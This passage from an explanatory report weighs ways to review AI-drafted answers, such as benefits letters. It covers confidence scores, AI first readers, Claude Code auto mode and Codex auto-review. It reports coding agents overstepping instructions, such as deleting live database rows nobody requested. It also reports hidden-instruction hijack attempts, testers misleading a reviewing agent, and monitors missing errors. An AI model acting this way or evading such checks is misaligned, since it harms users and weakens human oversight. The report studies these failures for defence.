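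Wang then had each model judge whether its own answers were true, and calculated how many errors reviewers would find by reading the 20% of answers with the lowest ratings. They would find 32% to 37% of all errors, compared with the 20% expected from a random choice, but only 7% to 23% of the confident errors. For one model, reviewers would have found nearly three times as many confident errors by picking answers at random as by using its ratings.

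The models were small and the answers were all numbers, so the percentages may not apply to letters from a larger system, but the mechanism probably does. If the source page shows last year's savings limit, the system will give the wrong figure every time, with no sign of uncertainty. Models' statements about their confidence can be even less reliable, since *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct.

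Suppose the benefits reviewers read only the 200 least confident of the 1,000 answers, and these contain 35% of the faults. About 60 faulty answers would go out unread. The reviewers would find a fault in roughly every sixth or seventh answer they read and might conclude that the sorting works well, because they never see the other 800.

Wang's own method gives a better signal by reading the model's internal activity while it answers. Reviewing 20% of the answers would then find 26% to 40% of the confident errors, but the method needs direct access to the model and fresh training for each kind of task. *VERDI* (2026) offers another better signal, estimating an AI judge's confidence from the reasoning it has already written. At the most favourable cut-off, flagging 17% to 23% of the judge's verdicts for people caught 71% to 88% of its errors. The method was less accurate when the researchers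 trained it on one kind of material and tested it on another. A team can use such scores to add answers to the reviewers' queue, but shouldn't use them to remove high-harm letters.

### A second AI system as first reader

A separate AI system can check every draft against the written standard before people see any. Suppose people on the benefits team still read the 400 high-harm answers, while the AI screens the other 600. It flags 80, which contain 80% of that group's 23 faults. People read those 80 and a random 40 of the rest. The day's reading takes 2,080 of the 2,160 minutes available, and about 22 faulty answers go out, nearly as few as with twelve reviewers.

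That result depends on the AI reader noticing what the drafting system got wrong. If it flags only 40% of the faulty answers, about 29 faulty answers go out. AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 confident errors that one AI judge made on one dataset. Three language models judging the same items repeated the wrong answer in 33 of 36 verdicts, whereas about 18 would be expected if the errors were unrelated. An AI reader from another company is therefore not an independent second opinion, and the team should test it with the same seeded faults used to test people.

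### Evidence from Claude Code and Codex

Most of the evidence on automated review in actual use comes from coding agents. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people blocked 13.6%. Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

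Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real work. But users chose their own mode, and people who work on live databases may prefer manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 of the manual ones and 260 of the automatic ones. Then each mode would have had about six seriously harmful sessions. Different flagging rates could also mean that auto mode's advantage is larger than it looks. The company doesn't report the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

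Anthropic also commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it reads. None of the attacks succeeded in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks switched off, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about the reviewer.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar system. It works inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files it can change and blocks network access, and has to ask before it does anything outside. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe how a separate AI agent now answers those requests. Their illustration from OpenAI's internal use follows 10,000 actions:

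| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no approval | 9,280 |
| Approved by the reviewing agent | 713 |
| Denied, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

The sandbox removed far more approvals than the reviewing agent did, which supports limiting what an AI system can do before automating its review. For the remaining 720 requests, Codex interrupted a person 3 times instead of 720. These counts show how rarely people were interrupted, but not how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. In a separate test, the reviewing agent stopped 90.3% of artificial cases where an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewing agent does not guarantee security and that testers misled it into approving commands.

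Both companies tested products that they sell, and their customers want fewer interruptions. They also published unflattering figures, including the 17% of real cases of overreach that an earlier version of Anthropic's classifier missed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the request leaves open exactly what the agent may change. It let through a much larger share of the harmful actions than Anthropic had reported, and some of those actions never reached the classifier because the sorting rules exempted them. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to a deliberately harder workload and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's figure. They published the test in April 2026, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's later changes.

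Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but it has kept extending auto mode, which *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes as the starting mode on every plan. This expansion seems defensible for routine commands, though neither company tested anything like a benefits letter.

### What the routines cost

The routines that make review reliable also take reviewers' time. If the benefits reviewers do all the work themselves, a month looks like this.

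| Routine | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Weekly specification clinic, one hour for six people | 24 |
| Seeded faults, re-checks and complaints | 50 |
| Calibration round every third month, with an hour's discussion | 13 |
| Second readings of answers that say payments will stop | 7 |
| Exception log | 3 |
| Total | 97 |

That is 13% of the team's 720 hours, so the team can check about 470 answers a day instead of 540. A manager who plans for 540 leaves no time for the routines.

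The weekly clinic alone takes as much reviewer time as 90 checks. The 90 answers that the team would then send unread contain about 8 faults, and reviewers would have caught about 7 of them. The team misses around 50 faults in a normal week, so the clinic has to bring that down to 43 to make up for the skipped checks. One good rule about deadlines might be enough, and it would keep preventing missed faults in later weeks, while the 90 checks help only once.

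### Why the clinic is the first thing to go

Suppose 520 answers arrive each day. Holding the clinic raises the share of time reviewers are busy from 96% to 99.6%. In the queueing model used earlier, the average time from arrival to decision eventually climbs from about 20 minutes to about 3 hours. If a manager cancels the clinic, the queue shrinks the same afternoon.

The loss is harder to see. No client is waiting for the clinic, and nobody can point to the fault that next month's rule would have prevented. The reviewers might object, but they have 40 answers waiting. Each cancellation also looks like an exception, even the sixth in a row. Busy weeks may well be when the team needs the clinic most, because a change in the law or a new version of the AI system brings more questions and new kinds of fault.

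A fixed time for the clinic helps only if no new work arrives during it. The team could take in 90 fewer answers that week, so that reviewers don't have to make up the hour by spending less time on each check. In a very bad week, it could discuss two cases in 20 minutes instead of cancelling. The team could also require the manager to sign each cancellation in the exception log, with a reason and a new date. Because the manager can start signing out of habit, a second cancellation in a row might need the head of the service to agree.

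Evidence for these protections is missing. The hand-washing research suggests that reminders achieve little once staff have no time left, which favours an intake limit over sternly reminding people to attend, but those studies did not examine how to protect meetings. The research on clinics and calibration examined what happens when people take part, not whether teams kept meeting through a busy year. A team that tries a signature or an intake limit can at least count its cancelled clinics before and after.
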